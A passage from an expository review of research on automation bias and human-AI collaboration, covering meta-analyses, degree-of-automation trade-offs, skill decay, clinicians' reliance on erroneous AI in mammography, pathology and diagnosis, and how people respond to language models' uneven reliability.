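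Reliability is hard to define for an alarm. Most pairs of aircraft are never in danger of colliding, so an analyst who counts every correct silence credits the program with a huge number of them. The conflict program's reliability was above Rein and colleagues' confidence interval when they counted a large set of these silences, and below it when they counted none. Whether the program passed therefore depended on which pairs of aircraft an analyst chose to include. The researchers suggested that controllers should help choose the pairs, and that engineers should also report the share of alerts that are genuine, although they found no reliable link between that share and how much an aid helped.

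Both analyses used only experiments in which people could see all the raw evidence and knew the aid could be wrong. Many people who use AI at work have neither advantage, so the break-even point could well be higher for them.

### Are people and AI better together?

People using an aid can perform better than people alone but worse than the aid alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested for both effects in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They analyzed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most experiments involved choosing among fixed options, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

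On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If only accuracy mattered, an organisation would on average have done better using only the stronger of the two.

The result depended heavily on which party was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same kind of interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

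| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The joint error formula supports this. For the birds, the AI was wrong in 27% of cases and the joint error rate was 10%, so people accepted at most about 37% of its wrong advice. For the reviews, the joint error rate was 31%. Accepting all the wrong advice would explain only 27 points of that, so people must also have rejected at least 5% of the right advice. People who scored 55% alone, close to guessing, had little basis for choosing which advice to reject.

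The results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one system. Using the better of two measured scores as the standard also makes the test slightly harder, because which score is higher depends partly on luck. There are also reasons besides accuracy to keep a person involved. The law may require it, or the person may notice problems that the experiment did not score.

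Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI and found much the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Excluding experiments with unusual results reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

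AI agents carried out the 2026 review, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. A second agent, built on a different company's model, checked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. This suggests the numbers were extracted accurately, though the samples were small and two models can make the same mistake. A bigger concern is that smaller experiments tended to show larger benefits over people alone, which can happen when researchers publish mainly favourable results.

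In the 2026 review, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of the work had better results. The earlier review found only three such experiments and could draw no conclusion from them. The newer evidence doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. But it makes sense that people would lose less of a stronger AI's accuracy if they did not have to approve every answer.

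Conversation with the AI may also help. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who could interact with a language model scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher than people working alone, and they gained even on questions the model could not solve alone. In a separate dataset where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing on the cases it got wrong. In the study, "synergy" means an improvement over the person alone, so its results do not contradict the two reviews, where the combination also had to beat the AI.

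In medicine, there is too little evidence to say how doctors working with language models compare with either alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten suitable studies up to June 2025. Only two contributed to its estimate of diagnostic accuracy, which was too imprecise to rule out either large harm or large benefit. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using it did not always outperform it.

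### Giving the machine more of the task

Designers can also raise the degree of automation (DOA), for example by having an aid recommend an action as well as interpret information. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that each increase also makes failures more harmful. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther.

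The idea rests on a meta-analysis that Onnasch, Wickens and two others published in 2014. It covered 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the systems from least to most automated, ranked their results from worst to best, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings matched. Tau is 1 if the rankings match perfectly, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if there is no relation.

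More automation was associated with better routine performance (average tau of 0.51 across 16 experiments), but with worse performance after the automation failed completely and people had to do the task by hand (average of −0.34 across nine experiments). It was also associated with poorer awareness of what the system was doing (−0.29). People tended to report a lower workload with more automation, but this association was weaker and was reversed in some experiments.

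These averages show the direction of the effects but not their size. They also give small and large experiments equal weight, and 14 of the 18 experiments used students as participants. The finding about failure concerns total breakdowns, which are hard to overlook, so it does not directly cover an aid that keeps giving advice after that advice has become wrong.

The 2014 analysis also suggested that the trade-off is sharpest when a machine goes from interpreting information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the average was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if those people may have to take over.

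The evidence for the −0.90 is much weaker than it seems. Only two of the six experiments provided data on performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin group that some of the analysts belonged to. In one of them, the life-support study described earlier, Manzey and colleagues found that people had trouble returning to manual control when their aid had also carried out the repairs, but not when it had only recommended them. In that experiment, the harm appeared at a later step than the one the meta-analysis identified.

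Experiments with wrong advice give the idea better support. Besides the study of pilots and icing, Manzey and colleagues describe a military command-and-control experiment by Ericka Rovira and others, in which wrong advice reduced the accuracy of people's decisions most when the aid had recommended a single best choice. This is one reason some designers prefer displays that show a system's status to displays that recommend an action (discussed in a later section).

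Other experiments found the reverse. In 2002, Bernd Lorenz and colleagues tested an aid that carried out repairs unless the operator vetoed them. People who used it spent more time checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only recommended repairs, which is apparently why they coped better when the aid broke down completely. The cause is uncertain, though, because the veto had a time limit and people improved with practice during the study. In the air traffic experiment by Bowden and colleagues, people missed a failure far more often with an aid that only highlighted conflicts than with automation that resolved them.

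The sharpest dispute is about whether the lumberjack effect occurs in skilled work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested its predictions with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant control room. They did not find the trade-off, and they argue that the evidence for it in complex work is weak.

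Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. They argued that it had too few participants to detect a moderate effect, and they objected to its measures, the kind of automation it used and how little weight it gave to the operators' own accounts. Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their conclusion. A small experiment that finds no difference doesn't rule one out. But a meta-analysis made up largely of student experiments can't show that experts are affected, because experts have usually practised for failures and several of them may be watching the same plant.

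Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, also found benefits from high automation in a complex control task. People reported lower workload as automation increased, both in normal operation and during disruption, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. But these results don't settle the dispute, because the automation was still helping to manage the disruption and had not itself failed.

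Automation's benefit in routine work is well established, but how much performance suffers when it fails varies with the task, the people and the kind of failure. Designers can't assume that a moderate degree of automation will be safest, because the 2014 analysis found no level below which people gained the benefits without performing worse when the automation failed.

### Skills that people stop using

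In the clinic example, the person's unaided error rate stayed at 10% however long they used the aid. If supervising a machine erodes skill, as Bainbridge argued, that rate will rise over the years, and people will probably become worse at spotting wrong advice too.

In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and three colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Casner's group suggested that pilots keep these mental skills better if they stay engaged while supervising the automation.

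Casner's experiment measured pilots' skills on the day of the test, but it doesn't show that those skills had declined, because nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier or compared them with pilots who had flown without automation. Some of them may never have been good at navigating without a map.

In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found clearer signs of weaker hand-flying when 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Long-haul pilots make only a few landings a month, so they would get little practice even without an autopilot. They also fly different aircraft and weren't randomly assigned to long-haul work. The study is good evidence that lack of practice matters, but it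 can't separate the effect of automation from that of making fewer flights.

The two studies are compatible, because a pilot can fly by hand well enough to land safely but less precisely than someone who does it every day. Neither result supports the idea that automation erases manual skill, and Casner's suggests that training only manual skill would miss the larger problem.

The most widely discussed evidence from AI comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that introduced software to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopies. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those still done without it in the three months after. They measured the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

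That share fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and other factors. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the software caused the fall, three months of part-time use was enough to make experts noticeably worse when they worked without it.

The comparison cannot establish that loss of skill caused the fall, because other changes at the centres could have had the same effect. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with the software, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Doctors using the software in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% they had achieved without it in the first period. Loss of skill does not easily explain why they did worse even with the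 software's help. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients could explain both falls.

Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have become used to waiting for the highlight and searched less actively without it. That would resemble the shift of attention in the monitoring experiments, and a reminder might reverse it within days, whereas a lost skill would require retraining. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign some doctors to work without the software for the whole period, then test everyone on the same recorded examinations.

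For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library that none of them knew. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

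Because the experiment assigned access to the assistant at random, it is reasonable to conclude that access caused the lower scores. But the experiment measured only how much people learned in a single session. It did not follow them for months or test whether experienced programmers forget what they already know. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations scored better than those who had it write the code, but the developers chose how to use it, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

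In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that prolonged use of AI erodes the skills people need to oversee it, and that people who learn a job with AI may never develop those skills. The programming experiment directly supports the concern about learners, though only over the short term. The evidence that experts lose skills is weaker, because the studies of pilots and colonoscopists could not isolate the effect of automation.

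If skills do fade, a test of an aid can also mislead. Suppose the clinic's aid were right in only 85% of cases. With the original acceptance rates, the joint error rate would be 13.7%, compared with 10% for the staff alone, so the clinic would be better off without the aid. But if the staff used it anyway and their unaided error rate rose to 15% after some years, a new trial comparing the same staff with and without the aid would find that it prevented errors. The joint rate would still be 13.7%, well above the staff's original 10%. The clinic could discover this only if it had measured their unaided performance before introducing the aid.

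## What happens when clinicians use AI that errs

In the experiments so far, most of the people who followed wrong advice were students or pilots using simulated aids. Clinicians now work with systems that learned from examples and make mistakes that are hard to predict. These clinicians make the same errors of omission and commission. How much this harms patients depends largely on how often the systems are wrong.

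### Cancers the software does not mark

Computer-aided detection, an early kind of image-reading software, marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist to examine. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with the software's output, and 19 others judged the same sets without it. Half of the sets showed cancer, and the researchers chose the sets so that the software was wrong on half of the cancers. Readers with the software found fewer cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark.

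In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalyzed an earlier study and found that the software slightly helped less skilled readers with easier cancers but made the most skilled readers miss more of the difficult ones. An average over all readers would hide the harm to the most skilled readers' performance.

Newer AI can cause the same problem. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they read 60 examinations with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. With AI, they also looked at the images of these cancers fewer times and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions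 influence reader performance on mammography*.

False alarms did less harm. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the readers rarely called a healthy breast suspicious because of one. This is probably because a reader can check a mark by looking at one spot, but has to search the whole image to check that the AI missed nothing. Metzger and Parasuraman's air traffic controllers had the same difficulty with conflicts that their aid missed.

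The shift of attention can also help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read mammograms with and without an approved AI system. With it, they were more accurate and gave more of their attention to suspicious areas, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). Radiologists look where the software directs them, so the result depends on whether it marks the cancer.

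### Wrong ratings and the reader's experience

Some systems rate the whole image instead of marking a spot. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the category, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were correct, and 12 of the next 40 (30%) were wrong.

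The last column of the table combines the two reported scores in the proportions of the test, 28 right suggestions to 12 wrong ones.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | All 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

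Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time, so only the most experienced group did as well as the fake AI. Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong and almost none when it was right. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, a mistake more likely to lead to unnecessary tests than to a missed cancer.

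These figures show how much the radiologists' accuracy depended on the advice, but not how much the wrong advice harmed them, because nobody rated the mammograms without advice. If an inexperienced radiologist would have got 60% right alone, correct advice added about 20 percentage points and wrong advice took away about 40. If they would have got 40% right alone, correct advice added about 40 points and wrong advice took away about 20. The experiment did not vary time pressure.

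*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings with and without AI. Nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Working alone, the inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm on those scans, they rated only seven as unremarkable. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without the false marks. Each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that experience gives full protection, but it fits the finding that experts can dismiss a false mark once they look at it.

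People may not defer to AI any more than they would to a colleague. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label.

### Pathologists and a number on the screen

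Advice can also pull a judgement part of the way towards a wrong answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, just over half of them with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. If an estimate is too high, a laboratory can end up running a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells and miss a mutation. The experts first estimated alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

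The AI's errors came from a real detector, which the researchers trained on one collection of breast cancer images and then used on images from that collection and two others. It was highly accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The mean error in the experts' estimates fell when they used the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of genetic test. In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert moved to the AI's side of the threshold, which corrected 29 mistakes but introduced 38.

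Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 changes as an automation bias rate of 7%. That is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so the share of correct judgements that people abandoned when the AI was wrong must be higher. But estimates like these vary from one attempt to the next, and no group made both estimates without AI, so some of the 38 changes could have come from looking at the image again.

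The study also measured how strongly the AI's number pulled on the final estimate. If *ω* is the weight a person gives to advice, then

final estimate = (1 − *ω*) × own estimate + *ω* × AI estimate

An expert who estimated 20% alone, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would have given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model across all the images, the weight was 0.44 on the AI's estimate and 0.55 on the expert's earlier one. The researchers call this pull anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen.

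A weight near one half can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates is the best policy when they are equally accurate. The experts also showed some ability to tell good advice from bad, since they gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own and 0.30 when it was further away. That difference probably overstates their ability, because when the AI was closer, the expert's first estimate was relatively poor, and a second look would often have improved it without any advice.

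The countdown raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. Harmful switches were equally common with and without it, at 19 in 280 assessments each. The average error in those cases was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4, but with so few cases and such varied errors, this difference could easily arise by chance. So there is fairly good evidence that experts rely more on advice when hurried, but only weak evidence that this leads to worse mistakes.

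More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this can also make them ignore good advice.

### Physicians and a language model

A written case gives a clinician less to check AI advice against than an image does. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers randomly gave half of the physicians unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

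| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These scores understate the effect of the errors because they include three cases without any. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, and all six cases were equally hard, the second group chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors, almost 30 points below the first group. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some may have avoided the errors by not reading them.

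The trial compared flawed advice with good advice and had no group without advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse for physicians than none. Both groups had 75 minutes, so it didn't test time pressure either. Sánchez adds that because every participant had taken the training, the trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but not that the training was useless.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for the same problem in a real clinic by comparing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with the notes of physicians who did not. It found no detectable systematic difference in history-taking, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is evidence against physicians copying the chatbot's suggestions wholesale, but comparing notes would probably not reveal a physician who followed a few wrong suggestions among many good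 ones.

### What happened in real screening

The best evidence that AI can help despite its errors comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

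With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. These figures didn't show whether they were missing other cancers. To find out, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026).

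| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to test whether AI increased them by more than 20%, and the confidence interval for the ratio (0.65 to 1.18) narrowly ruled that out. The increase in sensitivity was significant (p = 0.031).

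The improvement in sensitivity came mainly from finding more cancers at screening. Based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates amount to about 75 more cancers found at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

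MASAI tested a whole workflow, so it can't isolate the effect of the AI's marks. Sorting the examinations may also have helped. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they call an image suspicious when a list contains more cancers than usual. This could have made the radiologists in MASAI more alert when reading the examinations with the highest score.

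*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist working with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, and so did AI alone. In the Korean study AI-STREAM, where one radiologist normally reads each examination, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. Sánchez also cites randomised trials in which AI helped doctors find more growths during colonoscopy, though using it may affect their skill when they work without it.

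### Planted errors and natural errors

A radiologist who is very likely to follow wrong advice can still do better with the AI than without it if wrong advice is rare. Experimenters plant frequent errors because they would otherwise need an enormous number of cases. If one woman in 200 has cancer and the software misses one cancer in eight, a radiologist would see a cancer that the AI missed about once in 1,600 examinations.

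The next table applies the same behaviour to two error rates. The 71% and 39% come from the readers Taib and colleagues studied. The other figures are invented, based on the assumption that AI raises detection from 75% to 85% for the cancers it marks.

| Of 1,000 cancers | AI misses 130 | AI misses 500 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-missed cancers found without AI (71%) | 92 | 355 |
| AI-missed cancers found with AI (39%) | 51 | 195 |
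| Marked cancers found without AI (75%) | 653 | 375 |
| Marked cancers found with AI (85%) | 740 | 425 |
| Net effect of AI | about 45 more found | 110 fewer found |

With these figures, AI stops helping when it misses more than about 24% of cancers. The experiment and the screening trial can therefore both be right. An experiment with planted errors estimates what people do when the AI is wrong, while a trial in ordinary practice estimates the combined effect of right and wrong advice at the error rate found there. Predicting the harm in a clinic requires the experiment's estimate and the AI's error rate in that clinic. The radiologists in MASAI may not have caught the AI's mistakes, even though the trial's result was good. Dratsch and colleagues' result doesn't show that radiologists misread most mammograms in practice.

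How often an AI errs can also change how clinicians behave, which the table doesn't account for. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, so half of the images they saw showed cancer. They missed a much smaller share of the cancers than radiologists had missed in normal work. If the same is true of AI errors, clinicians will catch a smaller share of them when they are rare, and experiments with many planted errors will overstate clinicians' vigilance.

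Natural errors are not always rare. In the Norwegian data in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists detected at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, many of which may not have been visible at screening. The error rate depends on the software version, the group of patients and the definition of error.

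In some hospitals, AI has made errors at a higher rate than most experimenters would deliberately introduce in a study. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance to notice how poor the model was overall.

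### When the AI is better than its reviewer

A different problem arises when the AI is much more accurate than the person checking it. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI describes a study it published in *Science* in October 2026. In the study, general physicians and Microsoft AI's system, MAI-DxO, worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials |
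|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

If one of these physicians replaced the AI's diagnosis with their own whenever the two differed, accuracy on the hard cases would fall from 83% to 36%. A reviewer can improve on the AI only by being selective about when to overrule it. The AI gets 17 of every 100 hard cases wrong, so a reviewer who corrects a third of those errors raises accuracy only if they change fewer than about one in 15 of its right diagnoses to wrong ones. On the emergency cases, the limit is about one in 12.

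Access to a model that outperforms clinicians does not guarantee that they will do better. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with GPT-4 evidently left much of its ability unused, which is closer to disuse than to automation bias. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations.

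Clinicians who cannot tell good advice from bad can follow a model's planted errors, as in one trial, or fail to benefit from a model that is more accurate than they are, as in another. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, since a radiologist can inspect a marked spot quickly, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation is plausible, but no trial has tested it directly.

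### Errors a weaker reviewer can still find

A physician can recognize a wrong diagnosis without knowing the right one. If an AI attributes a patient's pain to appendicitis, and the patient mentions that a surgeon removed the appendix years ago, even a medical student could reject the diagnosis, because the student has a fact the AI lacked. Clinicians reviewing an AI's output can contribute in the same way when a scan belongs to another patient, the record omits a drug, or the patient looks much sicker than would be expected from the recorded measurements. A simulated case gives the physician and the AI the same findings, so it does little to test whether physicians notice such problems.

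Some AI errors break a simple rule, so clinicians can catch them without following the reasoning behind the recommendation. For example, a pharmacist can catch a dose above the safe maximum without knowing why the AI chose the drug. Other errors become clear later, such as when a patient does not respond to a treatment that should have worked within a day.

A weaker reviewer has little chance of catching an error in how the AI weighed two plausible diseases on the same evidence. The reviewer will also miss an error caused by a faulty laboratory result if they rely on that result too.

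A reviewer's usefulness also depends on what they are allowed to do when they doubt the AI. Suppose that in 100 hard cases a physician correctly doubts five of the AI's 17 wrong diagnoses and wrongly doubts eight of its 83 right ones. If the physician substitutes their own diagnosis each time, they will replace eight right diagnoses with wrong ones and correct at most five errors. If they order a decisive test each time, the 13 tests will correct five errors and introduce none. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI, and would do harm by overruling it, can therefore still be useful if they can ask for more evidence instead.

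## Where language models and agents fit the old findings

Each aid in the earlier experiments did one job, such as watching gauges, planning routes or marking mammograms. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, will attempt almost anything a user can describe in words. Developers call it an agent if it can also use tools, for example to run commands or edit files. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out that much of the research on reliance used aids that gave yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. They say it is unclear how far those results apply to newer systems.

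### No fixed range of tasks

The designers of a classic aid choose its task, so they can collect typical cases and measure how often it is right. No set of cases is typical of everything people use a language model for, and its score on medical exam questions is a poor guide to how well it will reconcile a company's accounts. The flight planner's designers knew that it ignored uncertainty in the forecast and could have warned pilots. A language model's developers cannot list the situations in which it will fail, because users keep bringing new ones. Brittleness is therefore harder to manage in language models, even though they cope with a far wider range of situations.

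A 2023 field experiment is the closest parallel to the flight-planning study. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as proposing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% higher. The researchers chose another task so that GPT-4 would fail at it. Consultants had to decide which of a company's brands deserved investment, and the spreadsheet was misleading unless they also used details from interview notes. Those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right.

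Smith, McCoy and Layton had also picked a case they knew their program would handle badly, but their evidence of harm was a count of four pilots against one. The consulting experiment was large enough to establish that access to a brittle aid can make professionals' decisions worse. Neither study shows how often such cases arise in ordinary work.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably solve the brand problem. Newer models have moved the boundary of what AI can do, but it is still irregular. In 2026, researchers asked several models six questions about small visual details in films. Step 3.5 Flash was almost always wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right, but all three failed on the hardest question, which asked what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. A user of the newer models would see fewer errors and so get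 less practice spotting them.

### Reliability that varies between similar questions

In the 1993 monitoring experiment, people caught far more of the computer's misses when its reliability kept changing. A language model's reliability also varies, but whether this variation helps its users catch errors is untested. In the experiment, reliability changed in ten-minute blocks, and a pointer visibly moved whenever something went wrong. A language model, by contrast, can answer one question correctly and fail on another that looks just like it, and the user may never find out which answer was wrong.

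Anthis and colleagues studied how people respond to a tool's pattern of errors. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the requests themselves. They would win 50 cents for each correct diagram, and the rules gave them reason to bid what they thought using the tool was worth.

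| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the observed success rate multiplied by the prize. It fell by 20 cents between the top and bottom rows, but bids fell by only 6 cents. So people noticed the errors but adjusted to them weakly, and they undervalued the tool most when it was most reliable. Some of this may reflect a dislike of gambling or doubts about their own ability to write a good request.

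The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable. Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, not a significant difference. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI did react strongly to a run of easy failures. The experiment made the pattern unusually easy to see, since the diagrams came roughly in order of difficulty and a summary followed. Users of a brittle aid most need to learn which kinds of task it handles well, and the average bids don't show whether people bid more for those kinds of diagram.

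### Fluent answers to questions people can't answer

A pilot can check a fire warning against other instruments, but a language model's user may have nothing to check an answer against, and a wrong answer can be as well written as a right one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this situation with 3,132 people.

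Participants answered the six film questions mentioned earlier, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it was nearly always wrong on these questions. In the last three studies, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for "I don't know". In the third and fourth studies, these participants saw a reminder with every question.

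| Study | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2: with confidence ratings, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: with confidence ratings, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
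| 3: no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
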